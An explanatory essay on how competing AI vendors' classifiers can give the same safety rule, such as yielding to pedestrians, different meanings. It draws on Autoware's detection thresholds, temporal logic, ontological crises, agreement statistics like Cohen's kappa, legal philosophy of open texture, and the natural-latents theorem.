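# Shared definitions of safety-relevant world states across competing AI vendors

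## How a value comes to depend on a classifier

People who build AI systems give them rules. For example, a self-driving car must not endanger a pedestrian, and a chatbot must take more care with a user who is a child. The system receives only pixels, laser returns or typed words, so it needs a component called a *classifier* to decide from these whether a pedestrian is present or a user is a child. Engineers usually build a classifier by training a neural network on examples that people have labelled. Each *vendor* (a company that sells such systems) tends to train its own, so two vendors can adopt the same rule, word for word, and ship products that apply it to different people.

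A *world state* is a state of affairs outside the system, such as a person standing in the road. A *predicate* is a statement that is true or false of a world state, such as "a person is in the vehicle's path". A *specification* is the set of rules or goals, written in terms of predicates, that a system should satisfy. An *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and relations that a system recognises. A car whose ontology has no entry for wheelchairs must classify a wheelchair as something else or ignore it.

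### One rule, from sentence to brakes

Autoware, an open-source project for driving software, publishes enough detail for an outsider to trace most of the steps between the value "do not endanger a pedestrian" and the sensor data it depends on. The data comes from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Each point has three coordinates and an intensity, but no label showing whether it is part of a person. One of the project's detectors takes this cloud, out to about 92 metres, and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. The only classes are car, truck, bus, bicycle and pedestrian, so other kinds of road user have no class of their own.

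The score expresses how strongly the network favours the class, and somebody has to choose the *threshold* above which the system will act on it. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) describes this threshold as usually a configuration parameter. Boxes that score above it become predictions, and the rest are discarded. In Autoware's *lidar_centerpoint*, an older detector, the default is 0.4. According to the documentation, the software stores this score as "existence probability" although it is only the network's confidence, so a score of 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance that someone is there. The choice of threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

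The rule then applies to the remaining boxes. Autoware's *Road User Stop* module stops the car for people on or near the road and has an on/off switch for each label. Pedestrian and bicycle are on by default, while motorcycle and unknown are off. An object counts if it is within a metre to the side of the planned path and is detected for at least a tenth of a second. The car then plans to stop, normally five metres short of the object.

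Autoware has a separate module for crosswalks. In its tutorial for a crosswalk without traffic lights, the car stops if a pedestrian is anywhere on the crosswalk and otherwise proceeds without slowing down. The fuller logic in Autoware's *Crosswalk* compares the times the car and the pedestrian need to reach a possible collision point, and plans a stop when the two are close. For crosswalks with traffic lights, the module also has an option to ignore stationary "pedestrians" that appear suddenly. The developers added it partly because the perception software sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a person.

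With the older detector, default settings and no crosswalk nearby, "a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path" means roughly that, for a tenth of a second, the network has drawn a box of class pedestrian, scoring 0.4 or more, within a metre of the planned path. Whether someone on an electric scooter meets that description depends on how the network sorts a shape for which it has no class. Autoware's *lidar frnet*, another model in the same project, has 27 classes, with separate ones for "pedestrian", "personal_mobility" and "stroller", so the definition of a pedestrian varies even within a single project. Autoware warns that if the classifier mislabels an object, the stopping module "may fail to stop as expected". Any braking then has to come from some other part of the software.

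### The same rule in logic

Researchers who want to prove things about such systems often write the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for what holds always, eventually, or until something else happens. *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) has a very short pedestrian rule:

□(p → ¬c) ∧ ◇t

The formula means that the car is always (□) off the crosswalk (¬c) when a pedestrian is on it (p), and that the car eventually (◇) reaches its target zone (t). The predicates are p, c and t.

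Applying this formula to a street also requires a *labelling function*, which takes a state and returns the set of predicates that are true there. It is written L: S → 2^AP, where S is the set of states and 2^AP is the collection of all sets of predicates. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes L as a set of event detectors that let a robot determine whether it is meeting its specification. Much of the theory assumes that these detectors make no mistakes. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) object to this assumption in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. They study reward machines, which are small state machines that track an agent's progress through a task and give it reward, and they note that most methods for learning them assume a perfect labelling function. Real sensors and AI models rarely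 provide one, and the errors lead the agent to learn the wrong machine.

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the ground-truth function from the agent's estimate, which counts a predicate as true wherever the agent gives it a probability of at least 0.5. In the paper's example, an agent in an office of ten cells must fetch coffee and bring it to the office without meeting an obstacle. One walk through the cells does this and earns the reward. But because of bad sensing, the estimate places an obstacle in the coffee cell, so the same walk fails at its second cell under the estimate. The paper also shows that no reward machine can express the real task with this estimate, because it assigns the coffee and office labels to too many cells.

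Suppose two vendors, A and B, both adopt □(p → ¬c). Neither car has access to p. A's car has p_A, the output of A's labelling function, and B's car has p_B, the output of B's. A's engineers can prove □(p_A → ¬c) about their planner, and B's engineers can prove □(p_B → ¬c) about theirs. Even if both proofs are correct, deriving the intended rule from A's theorem requires a further premise, p → p_A, which means that whenever a pedestrian is there, A's classifier reports one. This premise cannot be proved by logic alone, and the two classifiers may miss different pedestrians. The converse is not needed. If A's classifier reports people who are not there, the rule still holds, though the car may never reach t.

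*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates how much a car's chance of obeying a rule depends on its classifier. In the paper's simulation, the car approaches a stretch of sidewalk that holds a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing. It must stop there for a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise, and its controller treats every label as true. The classifier's errors come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to each true class. In one table, it recognises a pedestrian 10 times in 15. When the car can move only one cell at a time, the table directly gives its chance of obeying the rule. For example, its probability of correctly driving past a non-pedestrian object is 13/15, the same as the probability that the classifier does not call the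 object a pedestrian.

Badithela and colleagues then kept the rule and the controller fixed and varied the classifier's precision (the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of real pedestrians that it finds). With higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop both when a pedestrian was there and when no one was. Maximising either measure alone could not satisfy all the requirements. This is a toy model with a static scene and a road of 65 cells, and it probably makes the classifier look better than it would in practice, because it draws errors independently at each step. A real network that misses a person in dark clothing in one frame will often miss the same person in the next.

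Cars on sale differ in how reliably they brake for pedestrians. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing a dark road, and varied its clothing and the lighting. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the mannequin wore retroreflective strips. All three makers would presumably agree with the rule "brake for pedestrians", so a buyer learns little from that agreement about how each car will perform. These figures do not isolate the classifier, since the experiment measured speed reduction, and Kidd and Spivey think that either the hardware or brittle detection algorithms could be to blame.

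### Two ontologies at once

A related problem can arise within a single agent. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considered an agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each state according to how desirable it is. Its programmers define this function over the states in the agent's initial ontology. When the agent learns more and adopts a better ontology, the function may no longer have any meaning. In de Blanc's example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent moves to quantum physics, its new ontology may contain no atoms, and it cannot plan how to achieve its goal until it has translated that goal into the new ontology. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

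De Blanc's remedy is a map φ from the new ontology back to the old one. If U gives the value of old states, then U∘φ (translate first, then look up the value) gives the value of new ones. The map may be probabilistic. He chooses φ and a second map in the opposite direction so that each ontology's model can reproduce, as accurately as possible, the other's predictions of what an action will do and what the sensors will report. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and discovers that the corridor has five. The computed map sends each end to the matching end, which preserves the goal, and splits the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle ones. A goal attached to one of the old middle cells would have been preserved less well, because the new middle cell would then be worth about half. De Blanc called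 the method ad hoc and too demanding to compute for large ontologies.

De Blanc's agent moves from one ontology to another that it treats as more accurate, though the first keeps a special standing because the programmers wrote the goal in it. Vendors A and B instead run their ontologies at the same time, on the same street, and neither will replace the other. Neither ontology is the original, since the rule began as an English sentence that each vendor translated for itself. De Blanc's agent is stuck until it finds a map between its ontologies, but each vendor's car can go on planning inside its own indefinitely, so only someone who compares the two will notice that they disagree.

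It may be possible in principle to build de Blanc's map between the two models, but the construction assumes that both have the same set of possible sensor readings and actions, which fails if one car has lidar and the other only cameras. Its requirement that the map depend on the structure of the two models and ignore the names of their states does carry over well. By that standard, A and B each having a class called "pedestrian" is no evidence that the two classes cover the same people.

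De Blanc also considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal over the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the ontology changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because people care about what happens in the world, and an input signal is only a proxy for that. It also would not remove the mismatch between vendors, because their cars have different inputs, so a rule about inputs would differ from one vendor's car to another's.

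### Logic on top, neural networks underneath

A safety rule can avoid depending on a classifier for as long as it is acceptable to treat all obstacles alike. "Maintain a safe distance of 5 m from obstacles", an example from Badithela and colleagues, can be applied without deciding what counts as a pedestrian. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that engineers can sometimes formally define safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot formally define correct object detection. But a car that stops for every unidentified object will stop often, and most people want it to take more care around a child than around a traffic cone, which requires a classifier to distinguish them.

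Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of high-stakes AI offer a quantitative guarantee with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. They rank kinds of specification by how much safety each would give if it worked.

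| Level | What serves as the safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The intuitions of a pool of human judges |
| 2 | Natural language, with a black-box AI to interpret it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural components that bind certain human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | Formal parts that an AI composes and humans audit in full |
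| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in every context |

The five-metre rule belongs at level 3, while "Do not endanger a pedestrian" belongs, for now, at level 4. The upper part of the pedestrian rule is ordinary logic, with "always", "if" and "not". But nobody has a formula that picks pedestrians out of a cloud of points, so the predicate p has to be a neural network. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise notes that formal verification often cannot deal with semantic properties because they typically have no analytical form.

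A level 4 specification still improves on level 2, because anyone can read the logical part and a machine can check it. But the guarantee depends on the network that defines p. Vendors A and B could each publish a valid proof for the same formula while their networks give p different meanings, and an inspector who read only the formulas would not notice. Level 5 would close part of this gap, since people would have to audit every component, including the one for p. They would then need a standard to audit it against. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is a vague predicate, with edge cases on which people disagree. "Pedestrian" is much less vague, but it also has edge cases, such as a person wheeling a bicycle or a child on a scooter.

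Their definition of guaranteed safe AI also requires the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". A legislature can debate how many deaths per billion kilometres it will tolerate, but it is harder to picture one debating a lidar detector's training data, which helps determine which people the formula protects. For Autoware's five-class detector, that choice was made by whoever chose the classes and labelled the frames in the internal database of TIER IV, a Japanese driving-software company. An earlier release used about 11,000 of those frames, and the training configuration is not public. Another vendor will have different frames and labellers, which leaves open who should decide what these components count as a pedestrian.

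## What it means for two systems to share a definition

Suppose that vendors A and B both promise that their cars will yield to pedestrians, and that a man is crossing the road on foot, pushing a bicycle. To say that the two cars share a definition of "pedestrian" could mean any of four things:

- both systems have a class with that name;
- both vendors have adopted the same written definition;
- both classifiers give the agreed labels to a set of *reference cases*, which are example scenes that the vendors have labelled together;
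- both cars reach the same verdicts about the people they meet on the road.

Two systems can match at any of these grades and still differ at the next. An inspector can check in a minute whether they use the same name, but the man's safety depends on whether they reach the same verdict.

The ideal behind all four is a shared *extension*, the full set of cases to which a predicate applies. The extension of "pedestrian" includes people whom no camera will ever record, so no test can cover all of it. Vendors can only collect stronger or weaker evidence that their extensions match.

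### From the name to the verdict

A shared name is weak evidence of a shared definition, as the differences among Autoware's detectors showed. One with only five classes has to label the man and his bicycle as a pedestrian, a bicycle, or one of each. Another vendor's detector might have a separate class for people with bicycles and keep "pedestrian" for everyone else on foot. Both vendors could truthfully say their systems detect pedestrians.

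The vendors could go further and agree on a written definition, such as "a person travelling on foot". That covers a man walking his bicycle, but it is less clear whether it covers him when he puts one foot on a pedal and scoots, or stops astride the frame at the kerb. One vendor's labellers may decide these cases differently from the other's, and the people who write labelling rules for road datasets may also differ on them.

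Having models from different vendors apply the same document gives some idea of how much room for interpretation it leaves. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and had them judge whether 5,000 replies complied. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the replies as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the replies, depending on the pair. One parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the reply because it contained no falsehoods, and Claude failed it because leaving out established theories made it less accurate. Both are possible readings of a rule about factual accuracy. The scenarios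 were designed to force trade-offs between values, so everyday requests would probably produce less disagreement.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five open-weight models judged 1,000 real conversations against each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, though one dissenter in five is a low bar for disagreement. On the five most contested rules, telling all the models to follow a stated method of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly, generally reduced the disagreement. Vendors who want a shared definition to be applied more consistently could therefore agree on how to read it as well as on its wording.

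Some of the disagreement between models is noise. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two replies better satisfied a written principle. Different models agreed 73% of the time, but a single model agreed with itself only 81% of the time. On these figures, changing the model accounts for about 8 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement.

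Reference cases leave less to interpretation, but two systems can agree on all of them and still disagree on new ones. The vendors might agree on labels for 1,000 photographs, 40 of which show people pushing bicycles, and both classifiers might reproduce every label. But A's network may have learned to rely on walking legs, and B's on there being nobody above the saddle. Both cues are present in all 40 photographs, but on the road, when panniers hide a person's legs, only B's cue remains. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports a comparable gap among language models. Seven models from six vendors sorted 186 claims about the inner workings of AI systems, using the same codebook and calibration examples. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.66 when labelling the kind of method behind a claim and 0.56 when labelling the kind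 of claim. The paper had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement.

Matching judgments on the road are the best evidence of the four that two systems share a definition, and they do not require a shared name or text. But they cover only the situations the cars have encountered. A year of agreement about people pushing ordinary bicycles is little evidence that the systems will agree about someone pushing a cargo bike with a child in the box. Two cars can also agree because both have missed the same person, which is itself dangerous.

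### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of cases in which two systems give the same verdict. Suppose 1,000 scenes each contain a person, and each system misses the person in 50 of them. Both systems are 95% accurate. They never disagree if they miss the same 50 scenes, but they disagree on 100 scenes if they have no misses in common. In general, if both systems miss j of the scenes, they disagree on 2(50 − j). Equal accuracy therefore does not show that two systems detect people in the same scenes.

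Two unrelated systems with this accuracy would agree on most scenes anyway, since both are usually right. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two systems erred independently. In the example, p_e is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

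| Scenes that both miss | Scenes that exactly one catches | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 10 | 80 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 25 | 50 | 95% | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

For systems of equal accuracy, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as the share of answers that one system would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. For example, kappa would be 0.47 if B copied A's answer in 47% of scenes.

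When accuracies differ, some disagreement is unavoidable. If A misses 50 scenes and B misses 10, exactly one of them detects the person in at least 40 scenes. Kappa cannot exceed 0.32, even if A misses every scene that B misses. If one system is perfect and the other is not, kappa is zero, however good the other is. Klein and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting kappa without also looking at the two accuracies.

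The choice of scenes matters just as much. Add 99,000 empty roads to the example, all of which both systems classify correctly, and take the worst case, in which the systems never fail on the same scene. Raw agreement rises from 90% to 99.9%, and the kappa of the verdicts rises from −0.05 to 0.95, because both systems can tell an empty road from an occupied one. Yet they still miss entirely different people. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) avoids this problem by applying kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong, a measure it calls error consistency. In the enlarged example, error consistency stays at about zero.

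Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. Both were about 96% accurate on ordinary photographs. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the errors of people and networks overlapped little more than chance would predict. Testing only on ordinary photographs would have revealed almost none of this difference. The networks dated from 2020 and the pictures were deliberately odd, but *LAION-C* (2025) still found error consistencies of only 0.15 to 0.45 between people and newer models.

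Two systems can also have high raw agreement but a weak match on less artificial data. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), two classifiers judged whether a language model's written reasoning was faithful. They agreed on 73.1% of 10,276 cases, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. For cases that used a hint to test the model for sycophancy, kappa was 0.06.

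Kappa can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a "kappa paradox" in its human evaluation. Over 90% of the judgements were positive, which put chance agreement near 87%, so kappa was low even though all three annotators agreed on more than four-fifths of the items. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 trials, its 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, and the interval is wider for systems that are nearly always right. Vendors of safety equipment want their systems to be nearly always right, so they would do well to publish the number of scenes that exactly one system catches alongside any summary statistic.

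### Same perception, different action

Two cars can perceive exactly the same thing and still act differently, because their makers weigh errors differently. Let p be the probability that a person is in the car's path. Let c_fp be the cost of a false alarm, which here means braking for nobody, and c_fn the cost of a miss. Braking is a mistake only if nobody is there, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c_fp. Driving on has an expected cost of p·c_fn. Braking is the cheaper choice when

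(1 − p)c_fp < p·c_fn

which rearranges to

p > c_fp / (c_fp + c_fn)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version in which correct decisions may also have costs. Only the ratio of the costs affects the threshold.

Suppose A's engineers consider a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and B's consider it 9 times as bad. Their thresholds for braking are then 1% and 10%. Both classifiers put the probability that the man with the bicycle is in the path at 5%. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, A's expected harm is 0.95 for braking and 4.95 for driving on, so its car brakes. B's figures are 0.95 and 0.45, so its car drives on. B's lower ratio may be reasonable, because needless braking can injure passengers or cause a crash from behind. The harm from needless braking also varies with the situation, much as the cost of approving a fraudulent card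 payment, in Elkan's example, depends on the size of the payment. A car with a lorry close behind it has more reason to avoid a false alarm than one on an empty street.

The rule requires true probabilities, which classifiers often do not output. Autoware's older detector has a default threshold of 0.4, which would imply that missing a person is only one and a half times as bad as stopping for nobody if the detector's scores were true probabilities and the threshold alone decided when to brake. Neither is true, so an outsider cannot work out how a vendor weighs harms from its threshold alone.

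Even well-calibrated probabilities depend on how common pedestrians were in the training data. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them. Suppose half of A's training frames contained a person, but only one in twenty frames on the street does. A scene that A's classifier rates at 50% should then get 5%, assuming that people, and scenes without people, look the same in both places. If B has made the correction and A has not, their outputs for that scene will differ tenfold even though both networks extracted the same information from the image.

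### What evidence separates the causes

When the man steps off the kerb, A's car brakes and B's does not. B's definition may exclude people with bicycles, its classifier may have failed to detect him, or it may have detected him exactly as A's did but applied a higher threshold for braking. A bystander would see the same thing in each case, but B would have to relabel its data in the first, improve its sensors or network in the second, and reconsider how it weighs needless braking against collisions in the third.

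| Cause | How the disagreement behaves | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Different definition | It persists in close, well-lit views and follows a kind of case, such as people with bicycles | The labelling rules, and each vendor's labels for the same clear scenes |
| Different perception | It grows with darkness, distance and obstruction, for many kinds of pedestrian | Each system's scores on the same recordings, as the conditions vary |
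| Different weighing of harms | It disappears when both systems use the same threshold | Calibrated probabilities and the thresholds |
| Noise | It comes and goes when the same system processes the same scene again | Repeated runs |

*Cost Curves* (2006) describes an ROC plot as showing a classifier's accuracy on one class against its error rate on the other. Lowering a system's threshold catches more pedestrians but raises more false alarms, which moves the system along its own curve. If A and B differ only in how they weigh harms, they sit at different points on the same curve. Two separate curves indicate a difference in perception or definition. A shared curve is weaker evidence that perception and definition match, because the plot counts errors without showing which cases were wrong. Two systems could each miss 50 people, but not the same 50, and occupy the same point, so their errors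 also have to be compared scene by scene.

The causes can be hard to tell apart in a trained network. If B's labellers never marked people with bicycles as pedestrians, B's network will give the man a low pedestrian score, and the difference in definition will look like poor perception. Lowering B's threshold might make the car stop for him and hide the problem. A track test with a mannequin and a bicycle, in daylight and at close range, would show that something other than visibility was wrong. To find out what, the tester would need B's labels and scores, which only B can supply.

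### Cases that nobody has settled

Philosophers of law and language have given reasons to doubt the example's assumption that A and B could, with enough effort, write a definition that decides every case. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly applies to a car, but Hart asked whether it also applies to bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He held that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases, and that logic alone cannot decide those cases.

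*Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) replied that even the core depends on what the rule is for. A military truck mounted in the park as a war memorial would be a vehicle by any ordinary standard, yet it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. The same point applies to the man with the bicycle. If a rule exists to protect people who have no bodywork around them, he belongs with the pedestrians. If a class exists to predict how fast someone might move, he may belong with the cyclists, because he can get on and ride away. On this view, two systems might have good reason to count different people as pedestrians. But a judge can consider a rule's purpose after the event, having heard both sides, whereas a vendor has to settle it before the car leaves the factory. If each vendor decides for itself what the rule is for, vendors may lose even the agreement that a fixed core would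 have given them.

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann drew a further distinction, between vagueness and open texture. A word such as "heap" is *vague* because people use it inconsistently, which more exact rules can fix. *Open texture* is the possibility that a case will arise that the rules don't cover. More exact rules can't remove it because, as Margalit explains in *Open Texture*, nobody can envisage every situation in which a term might apply. Even "gold" has open texture, since a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and yet emit a new kind of radiation. A and B could agree that anyone with both feet on the ground is a pedestrian. That rule would settle how to classify the man when he scoots, but not clearly someone whose legs are inside a powered exoskeleton.

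Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. We may be unable to tell whether a word applies even when there is an answer. A practical objection is that jewellers trade gold every day without worrying about unknown radiation, so the mere possibility of strange cases does not show that a definition will often fail. Because such cases are possible, though, somebody must be able to amend a shared definition when one turns up.

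How unsettled a definition is today can be measured. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a panel of raters judges whether a rule permits a given case. The case's score is 4x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the average answer on a scale from 0 for no to 1 for yes. If the question is whether the man is a pedestrian, the score reaches its maximum of 1 when half of the raters are certain that he is and half are certain that he is not, but also when every rater is undecided. To distinguish these situations, the method splits the score into indecision within raters and disagreement between them. The split helps in choosing a remedy, because earlier work cited in the paper found that extra context reduces indecision and deliberation reduces disagreement.

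Drafters sometimes leave a text ambiguous on purpose, so that it can adapt to new circumstances or so that parties who disagree on details can all sign it. Dong and colleagues tested whether more ambiguous statements attracted broader support in two large public discussions and found no sign that they did. Their result concerns public opinion, but vendors negotiating a standard may behave differently.

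Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) suggests that A and B might not need a complete definition of their own. Putnam observed that people use the word "gold" competently without being able to tell gold from a good imitation, because they can rely on experts who know the tests. He called this the division of linguistic labour. By analogy, vendors could let a body of specialists decide what counts as a "pedestrian" and train their classifiers on the specialists' labels.

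The analogy's main weakness is that experts can discover the atomic structure of gold, but they cannot discover by experiment whether a man pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. Experts' categories can also differ from ordinary ones. The philosopher John Dupré pointed out in 1981 that the botanists' lily family included onions and garlic, which people don't ordinarily call lilies. If traffic specialists settled on a similarly technical definition of "pedestrian", two vendors could agree completely and still classify people in ways the public would not expect. Deferring to experts also requires experts whom everyone recognises, and at present each vendor can employ its own.

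Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that expertise and mathematics cannot resolve such vagueness by themselves, because drawing the boundary is a normative choice. They consider three theories of vagueness and find each one insufficient as a guide to design:

- *Epistemicism* holds that a sharp boundary exists even if nobody knows where it is. This suits engineers who hope to learn what people want from their behaviour. Dobbe and colleagues call the pure form counterintuitive, and add that the relevant behaviour may be sparse, or that observing it may require surveillance.
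- *Ontic incomparabilism* holds that nothing in the world favours one boundary over another. Its adherents in AI ethics tend to reject systems that impose categories on people, but it is an open question whether refusal alone leads to anything better.
- *Semantic indeterminism* holds that a concept is only as definite as a community's agreement about it. A and B could then both be right by the standards of their own communities, which leaves the conflict for designers or the public to deal with.

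Dobbe and colleagues conclude that when developers choose which features of the world a system can represent, they are also choosing whose interests it can take into account. They want the people affected to have a say in that choice and a way to dissent from it, and developers to keep open the option of not building the system. The choice of class may determine how much room a car gives the man with the bicycle, and he has had no say in it.

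Putting the value judgements into c_fp and c_fn, where the public can debate them as numbers, would only partly keep the definition descriptive. If a vendor sets different costs for pedestrians and cyclists, somebody still has to decide which class the man is in before either cost applies to him. For many boundaries, having an agreement may matter more than what it is, as with the rule about which side of the road to drive on. This is plausible for the exact height at which a child becomes an adult-sized pedestrian in a test, but less so where moving the boundary shifts risk from one group of people to another. Dobbe and colleagues face a more awkward difficulty, because their framework addresses the developers of a single system. A and B could each consult the people their cars affect, follow the process conscientiously, and still define a pedestrian differently.

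## Whether separately trained systems arrive at the same concepts unaided

A standard might be needless if vendors' systems arrived at the same concepts by themselves. People often do. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that human groups on different continents form similar concepts without any central coordinator, and the same could be true of neural networks that learn from one world. The argument for leaving vendors alone has five steps:

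1. Different vendors' systems observe the same world.
2. As the systems improve, they come to make the same predictions about it.
3. Systems that make the same predictions have the same concepts.
4. Those concepts include the ones that safety rules use, such as "pedestrian" and "under 18".
5. Systems with the same concept give the same verdict in the same situation.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "universality of learned concepts" for the claim that all neural systems develop the same concepts at sufficient scale, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. It also cites evidence that humans and machines do not necessarily share concepts. So even if vendors' systems arrived at the same category, the public might not recognise it.

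### What shared predictions guarantee

Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have completely different internal structures. This objection to inferring shared concepts from shared predictions is known as indeterminacy, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made it famous. For example, one car's software might track a man and his bicycle as a single object, while another's tracks two objects that move together. Both could predict the next camera frame equally well.

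Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent can rule this out. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, which could be two camera images taken a second apart. Each model also has a *latent variable*, something that the agent does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Alice's is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B. The theorem assumes two things:

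- *Agreement on observables*: both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, so the latent accounts for everything that links them.

Alice wants a guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whichever latent Bob happens to use. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then work out hers. She has this guarantee if and only if her latent meets one more condition:

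- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ_A, and so does X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

Once Bob's latent Λ_B is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But these two quantities are always equal in Alice's model, and therefore in Bob's, because the models agree on the observables. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of Λ_B therefore leaves only one possible value for Λ_A, which is why redundancy is enough.

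Redundancy is also necessary. Bob may use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is fixed. Alice's guarantee has to cover that choice, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob may also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. If both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Any chunk with enough molecules gives a good estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are roughly independent. Wentworth and Lorell use the colour of a bicycle to illustrate redundancy alone, since any small patch of a picture of the bicycle shows its colour. Colour would probably fail mediation because the patches also share the same lighting.

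Exact natural latents are rare, so the approximate version of the theorem matters more in practice. It measures leftover uncertainty as entropy, in bits, where the toss of a fair coin has one bit. Suppose that either observation leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, and that mediation fails by at most ε_med bits. Then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where the left-hand side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains for someone who knows Bob's.

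In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), then flips it 1,000 more times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε_med is zero. The second batch nearly always reveals the median of the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

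The theorem concerns idealised Bayesian agents that already make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that real systems will often find natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates and a system with limited bandwidth would tend to represent it. They offer this as an intuition without proving it.

### Three predicates put to the test

The following is an inference from Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, whose conditions they do not apply to safety rules. A yes-or-no predicate will seldom satisfy mediation. For example, knowing that something solid is ahead does not explain why two images of it show the same shape. But their proof rests on a simpler theorem, under which any variable that mediates determines any variable that is redundant. If each of two observations reveals A's predicate (redundancy), and B's internal state accounts for everything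 that links those observations (mediation), then B's state contains the answer to A's question. The condition to check for A's predicate is therefore redundancy.

The concept "solid object ahead" usually meets the condition that each observation alone is enough to detect it. Two lidar scans taken half a second apart will each show a parked lorry, as will a lidar scan and a camera image taken at the same moment. The condition fails for a thin cable, or in fog, where one observation shows the obstacle and the other may not.

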